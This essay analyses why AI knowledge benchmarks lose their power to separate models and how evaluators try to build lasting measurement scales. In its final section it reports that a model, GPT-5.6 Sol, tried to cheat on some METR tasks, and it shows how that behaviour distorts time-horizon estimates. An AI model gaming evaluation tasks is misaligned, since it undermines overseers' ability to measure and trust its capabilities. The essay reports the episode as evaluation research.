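Some of those scores had started to bunch together. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. On the organisers' leaderboard, the top model was clearly ahead with 54.8%, but the next five were between 44% and 47%, each with a margin of error of about two points. So the exam could still separate some of the best models. But its answer key contained errors, so nobody knew how much of the remaining 45 points was room for models to improve. The organisers were already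 preparing for models to reach what they call its "noise ceiling", and they maintain a regularly corrected version called HLE-Rolling.

Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs them without tools:

| Model | Reasoning (%) | Knowledge (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 58 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78 | 50 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 60 |

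On MMLU in 2020, GPT-3 was strong at recall and weakest at questions that needed calculation. The leading models now do worse on knowledge than on reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie on reasoning, so they differ only on the knowledge half. The gap there is eight points on 500 questions, or about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. Questions about obscure facts may therefore stay hard the longest in a closed-book exam. They are also the easiest to answer with a search engine, so this advantage would probably shrink if models could use one.

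The new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis had used only the 2,158 text questions from the original exam, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. The models are also newer, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 55% to 68% comes from better models and how much from better questions.

HLE-Diamond still separates models from different developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the comparison, scored 37%, 31 points behind the leader. But the exam launched with much less room for scores to rise than the original HLE did, or than MMLU did in 2020.

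### How long each exam lasted

The months in this table run from each exam's release. Those for Humanity's Last Exam are based on scores without tools. Retirement means removal from the Artificial Analysis index, except for MMLU, where it means the period when developers stopped leading with the score.

| Exam | Released | Best score at launch (%) | Months to 50% | Months to 90% | Months to retirement |
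|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9 | 15 | 39 | 39 to 48 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39 | 4 | 24 | 34 |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | About 72 | 0 | 17 | 19 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0 | 15 | Not reached by December 2026 | 21 |

MMLU lasted longer than both harder exams on which models have reached 90%. Humanity's Last Exam will last as long as MMLU only if models stay below 90% on it until April 2028. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU and GPQA, 10% on MMLU-Pro and less than 5% on Humanity's Last Exam, so a model has to know more of the answers to score 50% on the last two.

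Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started much lower than on MMLU but rose much faster. In log-odds, the best closed-book score rose from −2.44 to 0.27 in fifteen months, or about 2.2 a year, compared with 0.91 a year for MMLU's corrected scores. The filter made the starting score too low, which exaggerates the rate. But scores still rose by about 2.0 a year from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview, well after that effect should have faded.

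At MMLU's rate, models would have needed about five years to go from 8% to 90%, but at 2.2 units a year they would need just over two. The harder questions gave scores more room to rise, but faster progress used up most of it. If scores on HLE-Diamond rise two units a year from their start of 68%, they will pass 90% in about nine months, in the summer of 2027.

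## What designs make a knowledge test last?

Harder questions alone have bought little extra time, so test makers have also looked for other ways to slow the ageing. Esposito and Zhang sum up the problem in a formula:

B(next) = (1 − δ) × B(now) + A

B is how well a benchmark separates the best models, δ is the share of that separation it loses each period, and A is the amount its makers restore by adding questions. The loss grows as models improve and as developers and their models are exposed to the questions.

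### Starting near zero

Ofir Press helped create SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. *State of Benchmarks*, an essay on AI evaluation, quotes his advice to imagine systems "achieving -200% at launch". He means that the questions should be so far beyond the best models that they would still score zero after becoming three times as good. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) repeat this advice and suggest a score between 0.1% and 10% at launch.

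A low first score postpones the useful part of a test's life but doesn't lengthen it. Suppose that the log-odds of the best score rise by 2 a year, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam, and that a test is useful while the best models score between 10% and 90%:

| First score (%) | Years until 10% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

If models start at 0.1% on a test, their scores still have room to rise after four years, but for more than two of those years the test can hardly distinguish between models. Distinguishing a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% from one with 0.2% would take about 11,500 questions. If a model gets none of 500 questions right, its true accuracy is very probably below 0.6%, which is useful to know if the task matters. But when every model scores zero, the scores can't show which model is best, or whether this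 year's models are closer to succeeding than last year's.

Low initial scores don't guarantee that a test will last. Models scored close to zero on both versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles at first. The first version lasted five years, according to *State of Benchmarks*, but GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% on the second within a year.

shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that a low launch score is the wrong target. Test makers often get one by throwing out whatever current models can answer, which makes later gains look too large. They should aim instead for a score that stays low after someone has tried hard to raise it, because developers will try, and will find the easiest way. On MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images with ten options each, a model can get at least half the answers right without seeing the images, when blind guessing would give 10%. The remedy is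 to look for such shortcuts before release, for example by training a small model on similar questions and reading what it does. This slows a kind of ageing that harder questions leave alone, in which scores rise although the ability behind them hasn't.

The most durable form of Press's idea may be a test with no fixed level of difficulty. Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast that he looks for tasks he can make harder without changing the setup. MirrorCode's programs range from tiny utilities to projects of about 100,000 lines, so it can include easy tasks for today and hard ones for later. Knowledge tests have no exact equivalent, but varying how obscure the facts are comes close.

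### Rare facts and penalties for guessing

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, which they chose partly because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong, and each has a single answer that shouldn't change over time. There are no options to choose from. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted:

| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Not attempted (%) | Correct minus incorrect |
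|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 |

GPT-4o scored nine points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts Claude ahead by fifteen, because it left about a third of the questions unanswered.

In general, suppose a wrong answer costs k points and a right one earns 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from giving it, and none from abstaining. It should therefore answer only if

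p > k/(1 + k)

The old correction for guessing on a four-option test deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, which raises that threshold to 50%.

On a test of 100 questions, a hypothetical model is certain to get 40 right, has a 60% chance on each of another 20, and has a 10% chance on each of the other 40.

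| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Accuracy (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 56 | 44 | 56 | 12 |
| Abstains on the 10% questions | 52 | 8 | 52 | 44 |
| Answers only when certain | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A model scores best on plain accuracy by always guessing, as on MMLU. To get the best net score, it should skip the 40 questions it has almost no chance of getting right and still attempt the 20 it is likely to get right.

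The example also shows a weakness in the design, because the model's net score rises from 12 to 44 without the model learning any new facts. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on a slightly revised version. That gain may reflect both more knowledge and better judgement about when not to answer, and the net score alone can't separate the two. Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the avoidance of made-up answers separately in its index, with weights of 10% and 5%. The penalty makes the test more informative about how far users can trust an answer, but it doesn't obviously make the test last.

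Questions about rare facts stay hard for longer, as the results on HLE-Diamond suggest, at least for a model without a search engine. Asking about obscure facts is also an easy way to make a question hard, since the question writer can look up the answer. But the more obscure the facts are, the less it matters whether a model knows them. Few people would care how a model scored on a test of the rainfall in small towns on random days in 1911, even though the test would stay hard for years.

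The October 2026 update, AA-Omniscience v1.1, cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed the saturated questions and the 600 it had already published, rewrote ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added some new ones. Models scored only two points lower on average, and half lost less than about 0.6 points.

Removing saturated questions improves a test less than it seems to. For CritPt v2, the revised physics test, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 of its 70 problems that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it can also solve the 30 dropped problems, it would score 84% on the full set. The revision would then have increased its room for improvement from 16 points to 28, though it misses the same 11 problems on both versions. A four-point lead over a rival would likewise become a seven-point lead, but the margin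 of error would grow in the same proportion. The smaller test costs less to run, but it is no better at distinguishing the two models.

### Keeping the questions secret

Keeping a test's questions or answers secret slows the part of its ageing that comes from exposure. The October 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index was the first to draw most of its score, 60%, from private test sets or tests with withheld answers. These include AA-Omniscience, but HLE-Diamond, the index's other broad knowledge test, is public.

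Publishing a test's questions but withholding the answers is a compromise. Anyone can run the test and submit a model's responses to a central server for marking. This gives outside researchers access, but a determined developer could hire specialists to solve the problems, as the team at Yale did to check scores on CritPt.

AA-Omniscience uses a different compromise, in which Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the questions and keeps the rest private. It adjusted the sample so that models score about the same on both sets. Comparing a later model's scores on the two sets can then show whether it has learned the public questions, even if few people ever see the private ones.

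When a test is secret, outsiders have to trust that its questions and answers are sound. FutureHouse could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions were public, and as many errors in a secret exam might have gone uncorrected for years. A test hidden from the public can also be open to a company whose models it measures. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after OpenAI had announced a record score on the test in December 2024.

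Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions secret and publishing everything else: who runs the test, how they choose their experts, how they check for contamination, and when they retire a question. This is sensible and would have dealt with the complaint about FrontierMath. But it wouldn't reveal errors in the answer key, so a secret test also needs independent specialists who are allowed to see the questions.

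Running a secret test on a commercial model means sending the questions to the developer's servers. The developer may promise not to keep them, but each run still makes the test a little less secret. A developer can also use the scores to pick the best of many versions. According to *State of Benchmarks*, Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, before announcing the model. Suppose a developer did the same on a secret test of 1,000 questions, and all 27 versions had a true accuracy of 50%. The best would score about 53% by luck alone if their mistakes were independent. Versions of one model miss many of the same questions, so the real gain would be smaller. The test's owner can prevent most of this inflation by limiting the number of attempts or by reporting every one.

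None of this shows that private tests last longer, and the only large study of the question included too few of them to settle it.

### Replacing the questions

Questions that didn't exist when a model was trained can't have been in its training data. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a test built from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and datasets, and marked against fixed answers without another model as judge. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind record scores, the test's makers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test is replaced in about six months. Just after an update, the average question has been in use for two and a half months.

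With 1,000 questions, this takes about 170 new ones a month. LiveBench can produce that many because other people do much of the work. It draws on problems that competition organisers write and check for their own purposes, and on papers that researchers publish anyway.

The top scores on LiveBench have bunched together despite fresh questions, because new questions of the same difficulty don't keep the test hard for better models. LiveBench's makers also intend to make the questions harder over time, but this makes scores from different editions hard to compare, which is the design's main drawback. If the best model scored 70% in January and a new model scores 70% in July, progress may have stopped, or the July questions may be harder. Even if the two editions are equally difficult on average, chance differences in which questions each one includes typically shift the gap between their scores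 by two points.

The simplest way to compare scores from the two editions is to run the January model on the July questions. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, researchers have to use statistical methods to put the two editions on a common scale.

Dynabench takes replacement further. In this system, described by Kiela and colleagues, people write questions while a model answers them, and the questions it gets wrong make up the next round of the test. Developers train a stronger model on those questions, and people repeat the process with that model. There is always room for improvement, because each round consists of questions that the previous model got wrong. For the same reason, the score in any one round is a poor measure of progress, as were the early scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

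Phan and colleagues launched HLE-Rolling, a regularly corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, after FutureHouse's audit. They add new questions as well as corrections from readers. Corrections alone can shift scores considerably, as the Alibaba team's revisions did, so a score on a rolling exam is hard to interpret without the date of the edition.

Building a test quickly also matters, because one that takes six months may be out of date when it is released. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI suggests publishing a few of the harder tasks first to see whether models can already do them, and moving to another project if they can.

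### Questions that nobody has answered

The surest way to keep answers out of the training data is to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unresolved questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, on topics from mathematics to history and science fiction. Unlike most exam questions, these were asked by people who wanted to know the answers.

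There is no answer key, so grading takes two steps. Other models first check each proposed answer for errors, on the theory that finding a fault in an answer is often easier than producing a good one. Experts in the subject then check the answers that pass. When the test was released, the best model passed the first step on 75 questions (15%), and people had confirmed some of these answers as correct. This pass rate differs from accuracy because it includes wrong answers that the checking models accepted and excludes right answers that they rejected.

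Mathematics allows a cleaner method. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI chose problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer program can check. For example, a problem might ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to test for the required properties. Each contributor writes the checking program for their own problem.

A test of unsolved questions can't saturate at the level of human experts, since they score zero. But once someone publishes a solution to a question, later models may have been trained on it. To keep the test useful, its makers need a steady supply of open questions to replace the solved ones.

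Forecasts have a better supply, because the future keeps arriving. Ezra Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs it. The system generates questions automatically from prediction markets and from regularly published data, such as economic figures, and models give a probability for each event. When the outcome is known, the Brier score grades the forecast:

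Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the first published results, superforecasters did clearly better than the best model.

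Nobody can leak the answers to ForecastBench, and writing the questions doesn't require specialists. But results arrive weeks or months after the forecasts, and nobody knows the best possible score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster will give 70% and can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. How close models are to the best possible score therefore depends on how predictable the events are, which varies between question sets.

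Neither design is strictly a knowledge test, because the answers aren't known when the model gives them. Both still require knowledge, because a model that doesn't know what central banks do will forecast interest rates badly, and one that doesn't know the literature will retry approaches that have already failed. But a model's score could also rise because it reasons or searches better, even if it knows no more than before. These tests last largely because they measure something other than knowledge, and arguably something more useful.

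### Choosing questions by difficulty

An adaptive test gives each model the questions that suit its level, as some exams for people have done for decades. Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the method to existing benchmarks, including MMLU. It works like this:

1. Collect the answers of many earlier models to every question.
2. Use item response theory, which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together, to give each question a difficulty and a slope.
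3. Ask the new model a question and estimate its ability from the answer.
4. Pick the question that would tell most about a model of that ability, and repeat.

For a question with slope a, which a model has probability p of getting right, the information is

I = a² × p × (1 − p)

A question's information about a model's ability is a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is the question's slope. This is highest when p is one half. With the same slope, a question that a model gets right half the time gives 0.25a², and one it gets right 95% of the time gives about 0.05a², so it takes about five of the easier questions to replace one well-matched question. At 99%, it takes about 25. When a strong model takes the whole of MMLU, most of the questions are easy ones like these.

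Hofmann and colleagues found that, with a fiftieth of the questions, their method gave steadier scores on MMLU than random selection did, and those scores better predicted results on other tests of the same ability. They tested it mainly on models at different stages of training, most of them scoring well below MMLU's ceiling, so this isn't evidence that the method would have kept MMLU useful once models scored 92%.

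Judging by the formula, adaptive testing might have helped a little. Strong models do no better than weak ones on a question with a wrong answer key, so the slope, and therefore the information, is near zero, and the method will tend to skip the question. An adaptive MMLU could have concentrated on the hard questions that were sound.

But any selection method can only choose questions already in the bank, so once a model answers the hardest sound questions correctly, the test can't measure further progress. Adaptive testing also fits badly with Press's rule. If every model so far has failed a question, the results show that it is too hard for them, but not by how much.

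### The people who write the questions

All of these designs eventually need new questions. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper from May 2026, Esposito and Zhang argue that the limit is the number of people who can write and check hard ones. The work takes deep knowledge of a field, a sense of what is difficult for models, and skill at writing questions with defensible answers. In their view, ten thousand ordinary question writers can't replace a hundred people with these abilities, because the ordinary writers would mostly produce questions that models can already answer.

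The evidence for the argument is limited. It comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, and covers just over 1,000 people. On average they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. So if two people earn $100 an hour in their main jobs and the easy task pays no premium, the hard one pays $128. The difference is real but not prohibitive. The figures don't separate writing test questions from other work, and they don't show the cost rising over time, though Esposito and Zhang assume that it rises ever faster as models improve.

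There is a better reason to expect this, which the paper doesn't give. If current models can answer a share s of the questions that experts submit, and the test keeps only the rest, each surviving question takes

1/(1 − s) drafts

When models can answer 80% of the questions people draft, it takes five drafts on average to get one they can't answer. At 95% it takes twenty, and at 98% it takes fifty. Humanity's Last Exam took roughly five attempts for each question the models couldn't answer, though some attempts were probably revisions of the same question. Reviewers then cut the questions that passed this test to 6,000 candidates, and fewer than half of those ended up in the public exam.

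The prizes for all this were modest. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Spread over the public exam, that is $200 a question, not much more than the $150 or so that Scale AI spent on each grade-school problem in GSM1k. Most contributors to the public exam got no money, but they got their names on a well-known paper, which later projects may find harder to offer.

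Other benchmarks cost more, and the host of Epoch AI's podcast speaks of millions of dollars for a new one. Adamczewski replied that the value of knowing what AI can do is rising too, and that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test would be in great demand. Adamczewski is probably right about the demand, but Esposito and Zhang point out that a good public benchmark benefits many people who never pay for it, so its makers may not earn much from it.

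Money may not be enough to make a knowledge test last. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

Models can do part of the work of building benchmarks. When pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that they double his speed, though he added that people are bad at estimating this. shash42 asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for shortcuts in a new dataset, and its findings led the team to redesign the whole evaluation. Burnham has seen less help with ideas. For the open problems in mathematics, the bottleneck is thinking of a suitable problem, and he doesn't consider models very good at that.

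A model can easily write a factual question that it couldn't answer unaided, because it can take the answer from a document that the model taking the test doesn't see. Forecasting questions are even easier to write, since a program can generate them from a table of data and take the answers from the next row when it is added. Esposito and Zhang are therefore most convincing about difficult reasoning, where someone has to work out the answer and someone else has to check it. The need for expert writers is much less of a limit for rare facts and future events.

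### Longer life or a fresh start

Suppose a test loses half its power to separate the best models every year, with 40 percentage points of that loss coming from better models and 10 from exposure. After two years, a quarter of that power remains. Perfect secrecy would cut the annual loss to 40%, and the test would then take 2.7 years to fall to a quarter, only about eight months longer. The gain would be larger only if exposure caused more of the loss.

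Replacing questions can keep a test's power steady as long as someone adds half the original number each year. But after a few years hardly any of the first questions remain, so a score from the first edition can't be compared directly with one from the latest. HLE-Rolling, LiveBench and the pruned versions of AA-Omniscience and CritPt may keep their names for a decade without any single set of questions lasting more than a year or two.

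To last longer on one fixed scale, a test needs questions that span a wide range of difficulty, including many that no model will answer correctly for years. As calculated earlier, this range can more than double the test's life but makes its scores less precise. Adaptive selection recovers much of that precision by skipping questions that are too easy or too hard for a given model. Experts have to write and check the hardest reasoning questions years before any model can answer them, and errors in those questions may go unnoticed until the first models are good enough to give correct answers that differ from the key.

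## Can successive tests be joined into one lasting scale?

A scale can last even if every test on it eventually stops being useful. The target is then a level of ability, which any test of suitable difficulty can help to measure. Schools have used such scales for decades.

### How examiners link two papers

Scores from two exam papers aren't directly comparable, because one paper may be harder or one year's pupils may be better. Examiners separate the two effects through test equating, in which the papers share some questions.

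Suppose two tests share a third of their questions. Last year's pupils got 60% right on the shared questions and 60% on the rest of their test. This year's pupils get 65% on the shared questions and 55% on the rest. They did better on the same questions, so they are stronger pupils, and their other questions must be roughly ten percentage points harder than last year's. Alternatively, one group of pupils can take both tests. Any difference between their two averages then comes from the tests, apart from the effects of practice and tiredness.

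PIRLS, an international study of reading among children aged about ten, gives each pupil only part of its question pool. It uses item response theory to put all the results on one scale and follow trends between rounds. In 2021 the study also had to link paper and computer versions of the test, as Bezirhan, Foy and von Davier explain in *PIRLS 2021 Achievement Scaling Methodology* (2023).

The method relies on a property called invariance. If the theory describes the answers exactly, a person's estimated ability should be the same whichever questions they were asked, according to the manual for the statistics program Stata.

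Tests for AI models are in one way easier to put on a common scale than tests for pupils, because the same model can take dozens of them without getting tired. Evaluators therefore link tests mainly through models that have taken more than one.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' work, with an ability C for each model and a difficulty D and slope a for each benchmark:

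expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

An invented case with a slope of 1 shows how overlapping results fix the numbers. For a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)) then equals C − D. Model X scores 73.1% on an old test, which puts it 1 unit above the test's difficulty. Model Y scores 95.3%, which puts it 3 units above. On a new test, Y scores only 26.9%, so this test's difficulty is 1 unit above Y. Model Z, which nobody has run on the old test, scores 50% on the new one, so its ability equals the new test's difficulty. If we call the old test's difficulty 0, everything else follows:

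| Model | Ability | Old test, difficulty 0 (%) | New test, difficulty 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 73.1 | 4.7 (predicted) |
| Y | 3 | 95.3 | 26.9 |
| Z | 4 | 98.2 (predicted) | 50.0 |

Y has scores on both tests, which lets us compare X with Z. Z is one unit of ability above Y, which adds 2.9 points on the old test but 23.1 on the new one. Someone who looked only at the old test would think that progress had nearly stopped, while someone who looked only at the new one might think it had sped up sharply.

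With real data the slopes are unknown too, so one connecting model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues collected scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They had to use these scores to estimate 253 numbers. These were an ability for each model and two values for each benchmark, minus two numbers that they could choose freely.

The scale's zero point and unit have to be chosen, because the test scores don't determine them. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water to set its zero point and unit. Epoch AI uses two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

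The current version of the index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho and colleagues looked for the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones, but Epoch AI now calculates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes the average, according to its *Methodology*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of where it stands. The calculation uses no release dates, developers' names or amounts of computing, so a model doesn't rank higher just for being newer.

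A test's slope indicates how long it can be useful. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty, 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gain takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

### The trend since GPT-4

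Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models, among them o1, that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and another to ten earlier or simpler models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The first line rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6. Here are some of the models as they stood in September 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
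| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

On MMLU, o1 beat GPT-4 by only 5.9 points, but on the index it is 16 points ahead, which is nearly half of the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The rest of that distance was covered after MMLU was no longer very useful. The reasoning line reaches 166 in late September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that autumn.

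The index is not much better than a single test at distinguishing models with similar scores. Claude Fable 5 set the record by scoring 0.8 points above the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, but that gap is well within the uncertainty of either score.

A lasting scale must also stay stable as new tests are added. Epoch AI recalculates all values together, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. In 2025, Ho and colleagues published abilities for 17 well-known models in different units, which can be compared with the September 2026 values by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The other 15 models had moved by an average of 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace, and none had moved by more than 2.3. This comparison is rough because the two versions may have used different settings for some models. Still, the values were stable considering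 that Epoch AI had changed its method of calculation and added nearly a year of new models. But the two versions share many of the same old scores, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in those.

### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index on 27 October 2026, together with the fifth version of its Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. When the tests change, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. Newer models may explain some of the increase, but harder tests can widen a gap even if no model has changed.

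The Progress Index is meant to avoid this. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, it uses item response theory to estimate general capability on a scale intended to stay consistent, so that people can compare models released years apart.

Both continuous indexes therefore use the same family of statistics, but on different data. Epoch AI combines its own results with those from developers and outside leaderboards, while Artificial Analysis uses only its own evaluations. Running every test itself should remove much of the noise that comes from different prompts and settings, and developers can't pick which results to submit. But Epoch AI can use old published results, including MMLU scores, for models that are no longer available, while Artificial Analysis is limited to models it tested at the time or can still run.

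A company that runs its own tests has the models' answers to individual questions as well as their average scores. Epoch AI uses each benchmark's average because the individual answers often aren't public. Its result therefore depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entered both, its questions would get double the weight. It is unclear from the short description of the Progress Index whether it uses averages or individual questions.

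Artificial Analysis plots each model at its best-scoring effort setting. It reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. A point on a progress chart therefore reflects both the model and how much computing it may use on each task.

### A scale measured in working hours

Epoch AI admits that a value on its index means nothing by itself. A rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110, but readers can't tell from either number what a model can do. They can convert a value back into expected scores on particular tests, but this helps only those who know the tests.

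METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that anyone understands. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and take a geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. Run the model on the task, usually six times.
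3. Fit a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026) gives the mathematics in a note on its assumptions, from which the curve works out as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates difficulty from how well other models do, whereas METR measures it by timing people, which gives the scale its unit.

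GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish much faster. The figure also doesn't mean that GPT-5 can do half of any office worker's two-hour jobs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Human time predicts how difficult tasks are for a model on average, but it is a much weaker guide to individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

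Knowledge tests don't fit this scale well. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. By the same reasoning, MMLU is thousands of tasks of about a minute each, and adding more questions wouldn't make the tasks longer.

A scale measured in hours of human work may also have uneven steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

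The two kinds of scale largely agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to relate ability to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the relation on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so combining tests made the score more informative. Epoch AI estimates that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five index points. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, which would make its horizon nine times as long, or about 21 hours.

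METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks and puts the time horizon higher than the index did. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the index was too low by a factor of about two, which is reasonable for a relation fitted on much weaker models.

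### When the tasks are too short

METR needed the longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. For tasks without reliable measurements, METR relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. By February it described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

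The uncertainty grew accordingly, and the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, who had led the work on GPQA and was now at METR, insisted that METR meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The website Globaia gives the model's horizon as roughly 17 hours.

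OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then caused a different problem, because it tried to cheat on some tasks. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also tried the alternatives:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. They differ so much because only a few of the longest tasks are still hard enough to reveal such a model's limits, so a decision about a handful of attempts determines the result. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives the same model 161.1, with an interval of about three points on either side. That looks far more precise, and partly is, because the index draws on many more tests. But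 the interval is calculated on the assumption that one number describes the model.

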